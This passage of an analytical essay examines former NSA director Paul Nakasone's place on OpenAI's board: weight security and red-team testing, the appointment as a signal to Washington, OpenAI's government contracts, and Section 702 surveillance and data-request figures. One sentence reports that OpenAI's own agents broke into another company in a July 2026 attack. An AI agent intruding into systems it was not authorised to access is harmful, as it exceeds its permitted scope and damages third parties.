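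| Paying for it | Management | Vote on major spending as a director of OpenAI Group |
| Building the controls | Engineers | Very little |
| Testing them | Security staff and outside testers | Insist on an outside test and read the full results |
| Keeping them in place | Security staff and managers | Ask for the numbers again, and for the reasons behind exceptions |

The engineers' stage, in which Nakasone has no part, is the longest. They have to gather stray copies of the weights in a few controlled places and build an interface that lets researchers run and modify the model without being able to take it away. They then have to move 270 people to the new interface without stopping research. RAND thought that well-designed interfaces could greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity, so whether researchers accept the new limit or look for ways around it depends largely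 on how well the engineers do this work.

Nakasone's best opportunity comes earlier, when leadership decides whether 30 people or 300 should have access to a secret. The committee can review that decision. The head of research may tell leadership that a limit of 30 would delay the next model by a month. An ordinary director would have trouble telling whether that was a real engineering problem or just an inconvenience. Nakasone could ask how government programmes with similar secrets handle it, and he would know people who could check the answer.

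Some of RAND's SL4 measures require this kind of authority, such as giving the security team the power to refuse compromises, putting leak prevention ahead of other goals, and vetting investors. A security engineer can recommend these policies, but only leadership or the board can impose them on the rest of the company. Leadership or the board must also impose projects that take years to bring benefits, such as a redesigned data centre, because managers under pressure to release the next model have good reasons to postpone them. This is the best argument that a director can add something that even an excellent head of security cannot.

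Testing is nearly as important. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes regular attempts to steal the weights, by automated tools and by people. If a test team copies them, managers may be tempted to describe this as a minor problem they have already fixed. A director can make that harder by asking for the original report and a second test after the repair. He would also know that a failed attempt may mean only that the testers were not good enough.

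All of this takes time, and Nakasone also had his work at Vanderbilt University, where he was a research professor of engineering, an adviser to the chancellor and head of the defence institute. He could still ask for a handful of numbers every few months and follow up when they looked wrong, but he could not keep track of thousands of individual permissions or notice for himself that someone had made an extra copy of the weights for an urgent experiment.

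### Whether the appointment made a difference

OpenAI's security measures became stricter after Nakasone arrived, but the timing doesn't show that he was responsible. The September 2024 measures came from a review that had begun before he joined. Knight, the head of security, was also on the committee for that review and could easily have proposed the additional security staff and stricter limits on information. Rob Joyce, who was already advising the company, could have supplied much of the same knowledge of foreign hackers.

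According to accounts of the 2025 changes, DeepSeek was the immediate cause. The Decoder also listed Nakasone and Dane Stuckey, who came from the data company Palantir, among the security experts with military backgrounds whom OpenAI had hired. Their jobs are very different. Stuckey became OpenAI's chief information security officer, with a staff and daily responsibility for its defences, while Nakasone is a director who oversees the people doing such work.

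OpenAI also kept looking for outside expertise. In December 2025, Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company would set up a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group through which experienced cyber defenders would work closely with its teams. Having a former NSA director on the board had evidently not met that need, which is unsurprising, since practising defenders know more about current tools and techniques than a retired general does.

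Nakasone's statement on his appointment does little to show whether it added security capacity. In the announcement by OpenAI (2024), he said that the company's dedication to its mission fitted his values and experience in public service, and that he looked forward to helping make AGI safe and beneficial. He did not mention model weights, espionage or anything he intended to change. His silence on the details is reasonable, since discussing the company's weaknesses in public would help its attackers, but it leaves outsiders unable to trace any security measure to him.

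The most convincing evidence that Nakasone's appointment improved security would be a measure that managers had resisted and then adopted because he insisted. It would also help to know how many people could copy the model weights before and after he joined, and OpenAI could probably publish a rough figure without helping a thief. That figure alone wouldn't show that any reduction was his idea.

Simply comparing breaches at companies with and without security experts on their boards would be a misleading test of whether such experts help. Companies often look for these directors after a breach, or because they expect to become a target. The boards with the most expertise may therefore belong to the companies with the most breaches, even if every expert makes his own company safer. Experts may also improve detection and encourage disclosure, which raises the number of *known* breaches while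 reducing the damage. The comparison can also overstate the benefit of experts, since a rich and careful company may be more likely both to appoint one and to pay for good security.

A better study would compare companies of similar size that faced similar attackers and had similar breach records before one of them appointed an expert. It would also have to separate newly discovered old intrusions from new ones. Such a study would be difficult even for ordinary companies, and OpenAI has only a few close equivalents.

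Counting security incidents before and after Nakasone joined OpenAI would be a misleading way to judge his effect. The company had one publicly known intrusion into its internal systems before he joined. Afterward, a supplier lost some of OpenAI's customers' data, and OpenAI's own agents broke into another company. These incidents don't show that he made OpenAI less secure, because by 2026 it was a much bigger target and was running far more dangerous models. But the July 2026 attack does count against the most optimistic view of his appointment. He had been on the committee for two years, and the attack exploited gaps in isolation and monitoring, which are basic concerns for anyone who has run an intelligence agency.

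## The appointment as a signal to Washington

On the second reading of the appointment, much of its value came from being visible to outsiders, who can see almost nothing of what Nakasone does for OpenAI's security. Officials in Washington had no good way to inspect the company's defences, but they knew Nakasone. They could reason that a company careless with dangerous technology would not want him looking around.

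That is a signalling argument, an idea the economist Michael Spence introduced in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In the paper, employers can't observe an applicant's ability but can see how much education he has. If able people find education easier than others do, a degree is evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful for the job. If everyone found a degree equally easy, weak applicants would get one too, and employers could infer nothing from it.

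Publicity lacks that difference, because a company can announce its commitment to security just as easily whether or not it means it. Lobbying openly asks for something, as OpenAI did when it sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan (Lehane, 2025). Hiring for contacts gives a company knowledge of government and introductions to the people in it. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI hired Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, to lead a new team working on AI policy and the company's internal governance. Axios wrote that the company had gained someone "who knows government" (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

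A single appointment can both bring a company contacts and send a signal to outsiders. The contacts are useful even if nobody outside the company has heard of the appointee, but the signal works only on people who know about the appointment.

### What a careless company would pay

Two hypothetical AI companies look the same from outside, but one is careful about security and the other is careless. Either could put a former NSA chief on its board, and the trust it would gain from officials is worth 4 in arbitrary units. His scrutiny would place a burden of 2 on the careful company, in managers' time and minor repairs. The burden on the careless company would be 6, because he would find serious faults and either insist on expensive changes or resign, prompting questions about why he left.

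| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny costs 2 and 6 | 4 − 2 = 2, so it appoints him | 4 − 6 = −2, so it does not |
| Scrutiny costs 2 and 2 | 4 − 2 = 2, so it appoints him | 4 − 2 = 2, so it appoints him |

When scrutiny costs the careful company 2 and the careless company 6, only the careful one makes the appointment, and officials can tell the two apart. When scrutiny costs both companies 2, perhaps because managers control what the director sees, both appoint him. If half of all such companies are careful, then half of those with a former NSA chief on the board are careful too, and officials learn nothing from the appointment. The signal also fails when the costs are unequal, as long as the careless company's cost is below 4, because it will still make the appointment.

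Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. If four in five careful companies would accept such a director, and two in five careless ones would, an official who initially thought a company equally likely to be careful or careless should raise the probability that it is careful to two in three after learning that it has one. The appointment would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't justify an end to checks on the company.

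The risk to OpenAI would come from what Nakasone might do with what he learned. He could press management for changes, and his resignation over security would be very damaging. But in June 2024 the committee was still an advisory group made up mostly of OpenAI's own people. A careless company could have expected to get through its scrutiny with little difficulty, so the appointment was at first a weak signal about security. It became stronger when the committee gained authority to delay releases that September, and stronger again with the 2025 memorandum, because a careless company had more to lose from having him there.

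Nakasone's decision to join was evidence too, since he was risking his own reputation. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Axios that the general had plenty of options after leaving government. However, Nakasone presumably knew much less about OpenAI's defences when he joined. The fact that he stayed after the Hugging Face attack is slightly better evidence, because by then he had had two years to examine them. But a conscientious director might also stay to fix the problems he had found.

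The appointment was probably a better signal of OpenAI's willingness to work with the military and intelligence agencies. A company that meant to keep its distance from them would have annoyed some of its staff and users by appointing a former NSA director, without gaining any contracts. Snowden's immediate attack on the appointment showed that the backlash was real. But careful and careless companies would have faced the same backlash, so officials could learn nothing from it about how well OpenAI protected its models.

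### Who was supposed to be reassured

Congress had the most reason to rely on a signal like Nakasone's appointment. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, said that Congress lacked "the technical fluency to deal with these problems" and that only ten members had engineering backgrounds, according to ClearanceJobs. Members who can't judge a company's account of its security may reasonably ask whether someone they trust has looked at it.

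Defence and intelligence agencies, by contrast, employ people who can test a product, and they can make a security review a condition of buying it. They needed less help judging OpenAI's technology, but may have wanted to know whether a San Francisco research company that had until recently banned military use would be a reliable supplier. Having a retired general on the board may have helped reassure them.

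Critics of OpenAI's safety record were the hardest to reassure. In early June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies had published an open letter about the technology's dangers. Fast Company Middle East's *Who is Paul Nakasone, OpenAI’s newest board member?* quotes their view that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not sufficient to overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. A board committee with a new member is still that kind of structure. Nakasone's expertise also did not bear on Leike's main complaints, which concerned alignment research.

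OpenAI presented the appointment as evidence of its good intentions. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it "reflects OpenAI's commitment to safety and security", although the company also gave practical reasons for wanting Nakasone's help. Most contemporary observers looked at what it would do for OpenAI's reputation:

- Warner called Nakasone a "huge get" and said nobody in the security community was more respected. He thought the general would also bring expertise on election security and a realistic view of China.
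- The Associated Press report carried the headline Fortune's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024) gave it, which is about how others see the company's security more than about the security itself.
- The Washington Post, in a report republished by the Sun Journal, connected the appointment with OpenAI's attempt to build a more sophisticated government relations strategy and to persuade policymakers that American AI companies were a bulwark against China.
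- A commenter called kromem, discussing the announcement by OpenAI on the forum LessWrong, thought it looked more like a way to win contracts from the military and intelligence agencies.

The Post's interpretation fits what Nakasone had told the newspaper in an interview. He said he wanted American companies to "have the lead" in AI, which he thought might be the disruptive technology of the century. Few potential directors had better credentials for making that argument in Washington.

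### The senators' letters

On 22 July 2024, less than six weeks after the appointment, five U.S. senators wrote to Altman with twelve questions about OpenAI's safety, security and treatment of employees. Brian Schatz led the group, and Warner also signed. They asked what protections OpenAI had or planned to stop "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" from stealing a model, and whether its employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity. They also asked whether OpenAI would let government agencies test its next model before release.

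The senators asked whether OpenAI planned to involve independent experts on safe and responsible AI development in its governance, "such as in its safety and security committee". They did not mention Nakasone, who was already on the committee. He was independent of management, but his expertise was in cybersecurity. Kolter, who joined the following month, was much closer to the kind of expert they had described.

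Warner's signature is the most interesting because he had praised Nakasone without reservation in June, yet in July he still wanted to know how OpenAI would prevent the theft of its models. Between those dates, the Times had revealed the 2023 intrusion, and the senators cited that report in their letter. Warner evidently respected Nakasone but did not take OpenAI's security on trust. Officials should respond to such an appointment this way, since a careless company might have been able to send the same signal.

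After the senators wrote, OpenAI posted several updates on X about its safety work. DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI’s safety and governance after whistleblower claims* (2024) reports that the company pointed to the new committee and Nakasone's place on it as a recent step to strengthen safety. The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* also reports that the posts referred to the committee, and says they may have been a response to the letter. This is the clearest known case of OpenAI using Nakasone's appointment to reassure people while Congress was asking questions.

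Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the formal reply on 31 July. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that he cited the committee and its review, but its account of the letter does not mention Nakasone. Kwon also promised that OpenAI would uphold its pledge to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research over several years, and that it would not enforce most of its non-disparagement agreements. Employees would know if the company broke these commitments.

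Questions continued after the reply, with Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, writing to OpenAI on 1 August about agreements that might stop employees from reporting concerns to the authorities. His staff had already spoken to the company's staff twice in July. He cited press reports about the risks of letting OpenAI police its own safety, and asked for copies of the revised agreements and a list of employees' requests to disclose information to federal authorities.

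A week later, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) responded to Kwon's letter. They asked for a flowchart of OpenAI's safety reviews showing who could veto a product's release and who could overrule the veto. Kwon had told the senators about a "Deployment Safety Board" that would approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. Warren and Trahan asked what that level was and how the board made its decisions. They also asked about Altman's investments in companies that did business with OpenAI.

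Neither letter mentioned Nakasone or the committee. The committee would have been a poor answer to the question of vetoes anyway, because it gained its authority over releases only five weeks later. Warren and Trahan's letter may have contributed to that change, but the timing is weak evidence that it did, because the committee's own review was already under way.

By 2026 the committee itself was drawing questions from Congress. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Altman on 9 September about the Hugging Face attack. He asked when the committee had learned of the breaches, what part it had played in overseeing the investigation, and whether OpenAI had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations. He described the committee only as a body that makes recommendations, which was two years out of date, so its stronger powers had apparently made little impression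 on him. He wanted mandatory independent audits of AI companies.

The appointment may still have had a smaller effect. Members of Congress might have written sooner, or more harshly, if OpenAI had had no one like Nakasone on its board. But the appointment did not persuade Congress to stop asking for evidence, if OpenAI had hoped it would.

### Government business before and after June 2024

The suspicion that the signal was meant for buyers is based mostly on later events. In about two years, OpenAI went from banning military use to supplying the Defense Department with models for classified work. Nakasone joined the board during that period, but OpenAI had taken the first steps before he arrived.

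On 10 January 2024 OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed. The new policy still barred customers from using its products to harm themselves or others, for instance by developing weapons. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems*, a spokesperson said OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, but would not comment on whether the rule against harming others generally excluded military use. The company later told the Post that it had wanted to allow uses such as disaster relief and support for veterans.

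Palazzolo wrote the following week, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, that the narrower rule could let OpenAI into the lucrative defence market. The company was also hiring for that market. In February it hired Katrina Mulligan, who had worked for the director of national intelligence and at the Pentagon, according to matt728243 in *The Supply Side*, a newsletter critical of OpenAI's links with the security agencies. The Decoder noted when Nakasone joined in June that OpenAI was already working with the US military on cybersecurity.

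The larger deals came afterwards. On 28 January 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov, a version of its chatbot for public agencies. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) presented it as a simpler way for agencies to access the company's most advanced models. Agencies could run it on systems they controlled, and it had extra protections so that federal employees could enter sensitive information. Government employees were already using ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *OpenAI debuts a version of ChatGPT for US government agencies*, so the company was partly building on existing demand.

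In June 2025 OpenAI brought its government work together under the name OpenAI for Government. It listed the national laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury among its existing partners, and offered custom models for national security on a limited basis. At the same time it announced a pilot project with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million (AIwire, *OpenAI Announces $200M Defense Pilot Under New Government AI Initiative*, 2025). That figure is the most the department could spend under the agreement, not a record of what it paid OpenAI.

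The most sensitive agreement came in early 2026, when OpenAI committed to deploying its models for the department in classified settings, with terms that include limits on surveillance. Talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the conditions for military use had just collapsed, according to Rai in *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role*. That July, OpenAI argued in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that democratic societies should be able to use AI to protect people and defend critical infrastructure, provided they do so in ways that strengthen democratic accountability.

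On 2 November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the US Army, as senior counsellor for national security modernisation, a new position. He advises OpenAI's leaders and outside partners, including governments, on how to use AI in national security and cybersecurity. He also suggests changes in policy and strategy that would make more uses possible, and helps the company's teams understand what security organisations need.

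Driscoll's appointment is much closer than Nakasone's to a hire made for contacts and knowledge. As Army secretary he was responsible for nearly a million soldiers and worked on reforming how the Army buys equipment, so he knows how an AI product gets from a demonstration to a contract. He has no announced role in overseeing OpenAI's safety. A careless company would therefore have no special reason to avoid hiring him, and officials can't learn much about OpenAI's security from his appointment. He was also not an obvious choice for pleasing the Pentagon's leadership, since he had resigned after months of tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026).

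### Did the appointment bring in the contracts?

Several explanations fit the order of events. Nakasone may have helped OpenAI win government work. OpenAI may also have decided to pursue that work by January 2024 and appointed him as part of that plan, which would then explain both the appointment and the contracts. And by 2025 the government may have wanted the technology enough to buy it from OpenAI regardless of who was on the board.

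The change of administration further complicates reading the appointment as a signal. Semafor's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT for US government agencies* (2025) treated the launch of ChatGPT Gov as a sign of closer ties with the new Trump administration. Altman had just attended the president's inauguration and joined other executives at the White House to pledge $500 billion for AI. OpenAI's military ties also extended beyond Nakasone. Coinlive's *OpenAI Deepens Defense Ties with New $200M Pentagon AI Pilot* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, became a part-time lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve in June 2025, along with executives from Meta and Palantir.

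In July 2025, a month after OpenAI's award, the Defense Department made similar awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each also with a ceiling of $200 million. If Nakasone gave OpenAI an advantage, it doesn't show in the size of its award. He may have helped OpenAI get its award first, but a one-month lead is weak evidence of that.

OpenAI's competitors also had connections in Washington. Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025). Google Public Sector, the division that sells cloud services to governments, had retired generals on its board when Nakasone joined OpenAI. xAI is not known to have had a comparable director, but its owner, Elon Musk, also ran SpaceX, a major defence contractor, and worked in the Trump administration until May 2025.

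None of these people had quite the same role as Nakasone. Chhabra was an employee, and the generals sat on the board of a sales division, so neither arrangement put a former intelligence chief in charge of checking the company's safety. This suggests that a company did not need a director like him to get such an award. Connections may still have been necessary, since all four companies had some, and finding out would require looking at the companies that competed and lost. The closest match to Nakasone was Keith Alexander, another former head of both the NSA and Cyber Command, who sat on Amazon's board. Amazon did not receive one of the four awards, though it may not have wanted one.

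### What research on connected directors adds

There is better evidence that connected directors can affect government contracts in general. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (2013), by Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So, used directors' past political positions to classify the boards of large American companies as connected to the Republicans or the Democrats. It compared the companies' federal contracts before and after the 1994 midterm elections, in which the Republicans took control of both houses of Congress.

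Companies connected to the Republicans had a large and statistically significant increase in contracts after the election, and those connected to the Democrats had a large decrease. The results held after the researchers controlled for industry and other differences between the companies. The main problem in OpenAI's case is that a company that expects more government work may appoint a connected director for that reason. The study avoids this problem because its companies had chosen their boards before the election changed which connections were valuable.

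The study makes it more plausible that Nakasone helped, but it doesn't apply to him directly. It measured ties to a party, and he had served under presidents of both. If the value of a connection depends on who is in power, a company with a director whom both parties respect might gain less from a favourable election and lose less from a bad one. The study also covers established companies in the 1990s, many of which sold products that several others could supply. In 2025 only a handful of companies could offer a leading AI model, and the Defense Department signed agreements with four of them.

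The study also cannot separate the effect of a signal from the effect of personal contacts. Contracts may go to connected companies because officials trust them more, because their directors know how procurement works, or because politicians do favours for their friends. Evidence that Nakasone's appointment worked as a signal would have to come from the buyers, such as an official who said that his presence had resolved a doubt about OpenAI's security.

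### A signal can also be true

In Spence's theory, a signal is credible only if it is harder to send without the quality it is meant to indicate. That is nearly the opposite of what people often mean when they call the appointment a signal, which is that it was for show. OpenAI could have wanted Nakasone's help with security and also been glad that the appointment impressed Warner. If Nakasone was going to be demanding, the two aims supported each other, because the scrutiny that improved security would also make the appointment convincing.

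The appointment could bring OpenAI trust without much scrutiny, because outsiders can't observe how closely Nakasone looks and the company benefits from his name either way. OpenAI could reduce that doubt by letting him and the committee's other members answer Blumenthal's questions in public, leaving out any details that would help an attacker. Their answers would do the company little harm if the committee had received early warnings and acted on them, but a great deal if it had been kept in the dark.

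## The appointment as a tie to the surveillance state

Nakasone's career reassured officials in Washington but alarmed people who distrust the NSA. On 14 June 2024, the day after OpenAI announced his appointment, Edward Snowden wrote on X that the company had gone "full mask-off" and that nobody should ever trust it or its products. He added that there was "only one reason" to put an NSA director on a board, according to The Decoder's *Edward Snowden warns against ChatGPT and OpenAI*, but did not say what it was.

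Roytburg recalled that Snowden had already criticised OpenAI at a cryptocurrency conference in April 2023 for refusing to give the public access to its training data and model weights. OpenAI appointed Nakasone partly to keep those weights secret, so Snowden would probably have objected to some of Nakasone's work even if it had nothing to do with spying.

Matthew Green, who teaches cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, thought that "the biggest application of AI is going to be mass population surveillance", as TweakTown's *Edward Snowden warns public about OpenAI after it appointed an NSA director* reported, and he saw the appointment in that light. An agency could use OpenAI's models to sort through phone records or emails it already has, so his worry doesn't depend on anybody reading ChatGPT conversations.

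The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has a similar concern about the government in general. Its *FISA Sec. 702 myth vs.reality one pager* (2026) warns that the government has obtained sensitive information about potentially millions of Americans without a warrant and wants to use AI on it.

Four claims tend to get mixed up in this criticism, and they need different evidence:

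- The appointment betrayed users' trust.
- It gave intelligence agencies a way to get users' data.
- It helped turn OpenAI's models into tools for surveillance.
- It made it normal for people to move between intelligence agencies and AI companies.

OpenAI could sell its models to spy agencies without giving them any ChatGPT conversations. Users could also lose trust in the company even if nobody had misused their data.

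### What Nakasone defended at the NSA

The critics' best evidence is Nakasone's own record. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies, without a separate court order for each person. On 12 January 2023 Nakasone opened the Biden administration's campaign to renew it with a speech to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a government watchdog. He called the law "irreplaceable", according to the NSA's *GEN Nakasone Engages in FISA Section 702 Forum* (2023). The agency said this was because many of its most important foreign targets communicate through American services, and OpenAI now runs one of those services.

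Manson (2023) reported Nakasone's claim that Section 702 had saved lives, along with the main objection to the law, that the authorities had repeatedly used it to look at Americans' private information. Later that year, Nakasone answered that objection in C4ISRNET's *Cyber Command's Nakasone urges renewal of foreign spy law*, saying the law was also "the protection of our civil liberties and privacy" because it came with oversight and transparency. He was responding to critics of the law, months before his appointment to OpenAI's board.

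He had a point about oversight, though it works less well than he suggested. The FBI's count of its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). But in testimony published by the Brennan Center for Justice, Goitein (2026) said the true number may be much higher because the FBI failed to track all its searches. EPIC also cites a recent ruling in which the court that supervises the programme found significant compliance problems.

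The NSA's purchases of data are harder to defend on those grounds. In a letter dated 11 December 2023, Nakasone confirmed to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency bought Americans' internet records from data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information. Such records can reveal which websites and apps people use. Nakasone wrote that they might come from devices used outside "and, in certain cases, inside" the United States, Fox News reported.

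Wyden published the letter on 25 January 2024, eight days before Nakasone left the NSA. He had spent nearly three years trying to make the purchases public and had blocked the appointment of Nakasone's successor until the agency answered his questions, according to Engadget's *NSA admits to buying Americans' web browsing data from brokers without warrants*. He pointed out that browsing records could identify people who had sought help from a suicide hotline.

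Reuters' *US National Security Agency buys web browsing data without warrant, letter shows* (2024) reported the NSA's reply that the records were valuable for national security and cybersecurity and that it used them sparingly. The agency also said it used technical filters to limit how much information about Americans it acquired. Wyden did not accept this, and in *Wyden Releases Documents Confirming the NSA Buys Americans' Internet Browsing Records* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2024) he cited a Federal Trade Commission order that brokers must get people's informed consent before selling their data.

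Nakasone defended Section 702 by pointing to its oversight, and a court approves the programme's rules every year. But the NSA bought browsing records without seeking a court's approval. His record therefore suggests that he is comfortable with collection that privacy advocates consider improper or illegal, as long as he believes it is lawful and useful. It doesn't suggest that he would break the law to pass OpenAI's data to the NSA.

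### Whether the appointment betrayed users

People type things into ChatGPT that they would not tell a colleague, and they have to trust OpenAI to keep them private. A new director does not change what the company has promised about their data, though calling the appointment a betrayal implies that OpenAI broke an obligation to these people. Under its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), OpenAI discloses user data to governments only in response to valid legal process, or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety.

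Users can still have a good reason to trust OpenAI less, especially if they live outside the United States. Nakasone had publicly argued for collecting foreigners' communications from American companies before OpenAI, itself an American company, appointed him to its board. OpenAI also gave users less reason to trust it by leaving the NSA's interception of communications out of its profile of him.

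The best answer to this complaint is that privacy also depends on security. OpenAI said it wanted Nakasone's help to protect customers' data, and a foreign agency that hacked the company could read people's conversations without a court order. A dissident in exile who fears the government she fled much more than the NSA would benefit if Nakasone made OpenAI harder to hack, but an American who mainly fears his own government would benefit less. OpenAI could have looked for a security expert who had never run a spy agency, though that person might have known less about how spy agencies attack.

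### How the government can get chat data

OpenAI's computers have to read what a user types in order to answer it. An app with end-to-end encryption can tell the authorities that it has no key to its users' messages, but OpenAI can't say that about the conversations it keeps. US authorities have several ways to make it hand over what it holds:

| Route | Who approves it | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
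| Subpoena | Usually a prosecutor or grand jury | Name, email address, payment details and transaction history |
| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause | Prompts, answers and files |
| National security letter | The FBI itself | Limited information about a user's identity |
| Individual FISA order | The surveillance court, on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Content and account information |
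| Section 702 directive | The surveillance court approves the year's rules but not each target | Content and account information of foreigners abroad |

A Section 702 directive reaches a company at the end of a longer process, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification. It contains the rules for choosing targets, handling information about Americans and searching the results.
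2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules and can approve them for up to a year.
3. The two officials send directives to American providers, which compel them to help.
4. Agencies select foreigners abroad by identifiers such as their email addresses. They had 349,823 targets in 2025.
5. The providers hand over the targets' communications, and agencies can later search them.

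Suppose the NSA targets an engineer in Jakarta who signs in to ChatGPT with her work email address. The agency could require OpenAI to produce her conversations. If she had pasted in a message from a colleague in Ohio and asked for a polite reply, the government would also have his message. An FBI agent could later find it without a warrant by searching for his name.

The example applies only if the law covers OpenAI, which is likely. Congress extended the law in April 2024 to what Goitein called "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations, and OpenAI acknowledges in its public reports that the government can use FISA to request users' content. The reports do not show whether the company has ever received a Section 702 directive.

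Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it, but existing orders and directives remain in force until they expire. In March, the surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target.

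In November, supporters of the law wanted to restore it before a new, less supportive Congress took office in January. They included Senator Mark Warner, who had called Nakasone a "huge get" for OpenAI. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating in early December.

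Wyden and other reformers want agents to get a warrant before they search the collected data for information about Americans. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress that agencies shouldn't need a second approval to look at information they had already collected lawfully, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). A warrant rule would cover only searches for Americans, so it would help the colleague in Ohio but not the engineer in Jakarta.

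Agencies don't need a friendly director to use any of these routes. They submit their demands through an online portal, and OpenAI has to obey a valid order whoever sits on its board. Section 702 was also the basis of many of the programmes that Snowden exposed in 2013. The government got data from American technology companies then because the law compelled them to provide it.

### What a director could change

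A director could still influence what a company does when it has a choice, such as whether to comply quietly with a surveillance directive or pay lawyers to fight it. A provider can challenge a directive before the surveillance court, and the government can ask the court to enforce it. In 2008 the court heard the government's motion to compel a provider that had resisted a directive, and decided that the directive was still in force even though the law it was issued under had expired.

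That choice became more important after the lapse in June. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that collection had not fallen substantially, but that Congress should renew the law soon so that internet companies wouldn't refuse to comply, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. An OpenAI board member who considers Section 702 irreplaceable might advise the company not to resist. He could also argue for keeping users' conversations longer, which would leave more for the government to request. Either would affect users' privacy without requiring him to do anything secret or illegal. OpenAI's published reports and policies show no sign that Nakasone has done either, but companies rarely publish such discussions.

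Directors read reports and attend meetings, and they don't normally have access to customers' conversations. To give the NSA covert access, Nakasone would need engineers to copy the data or build a way in, hide this from the security staff, and keep it out of the access logs. The NSA would be taking a big legal and political risk to get data that it could demand openly from the same company.

Snowden's post contained no evidence of such a channel. A well-hidden one would leave little evidence, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI could be slow to notice intruders in its own systems. This is a reason to check the company's access controls, but it doesn't make Nakasone more likely to be a spy. An employee's testimony, a court ruling or an unexplained transfer of user data would be much better evidence.

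### What OpenAI's figures reveal

OpenAI publishes its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* every six months. The figures below come from three of those reports and, for early 2026, from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, which gives only the number of requests. Numbers in brackets show how often OpenAI disclosed data, where it reported this.

| Period | Account information | Content | Emergencies |
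|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 (18) | 8 (6) | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests for account information rose about twentyfold in two years, and requests for content rose almost as fast. Nakasone joined the board near the end of the first period, but he probably didn't cause the increase. Police and prosecutors were learning that suspects confide in chatbots, and far more people were using ChatGPT.

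Nakasone's influence would be more likely to show in how often OpenAI complied with requests. OpenAI disclosed content in response to 75 percent of requests in the first half of 2024, 77 percent in the second half and 83 percent in late 2025. This small rise could easily be due to chance, since there were only eight requests in the first period. For account information, the rate rose from 62 percent to 75 percent, then fell to 65 percent.

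These figures leave out the requests that matter most to Snowden's criticism. US law lets companies report national security requests only in broad ranges, and OpenAI combines FISA requests and national security letters in one total. For July to December 2025, it reported 0 to 249 requests affecting 0 to 249 accounts, so it may have received none or more than one a day. Readers can't tell which legal power the government used or whether the number of requests is growing. Competitors' figures have similar limits, and Anthropic publishes its own once a year, after a one-year delay.

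If the report is accurate, national security orders affected at most 249 OpenAI accounts in those six months, a tiny fraction of its users. That is hard to reconcile with mass collection of chats through legal orders. But a count of accounts may not include other people whose messages appear in a target's conversations. The reports also don't cover data that agencies buy from brokers, intercept abroad or steal. Browsing records of the kind the NSA bought could reveal that somebody used ChatGPT, though not normally what they typed.

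### The 2026 agreement for classified work

Green's worry about AI as a tool for surveillance became much more concrete on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Defense Department's classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the department, sets three "red lines" that bar the use of OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system.

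The contract language OpenAI published was looser. It allowed the department to use the models for "all lawful purposes", but not for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Intelligence work with private information had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, and with FISA and other existing rules.

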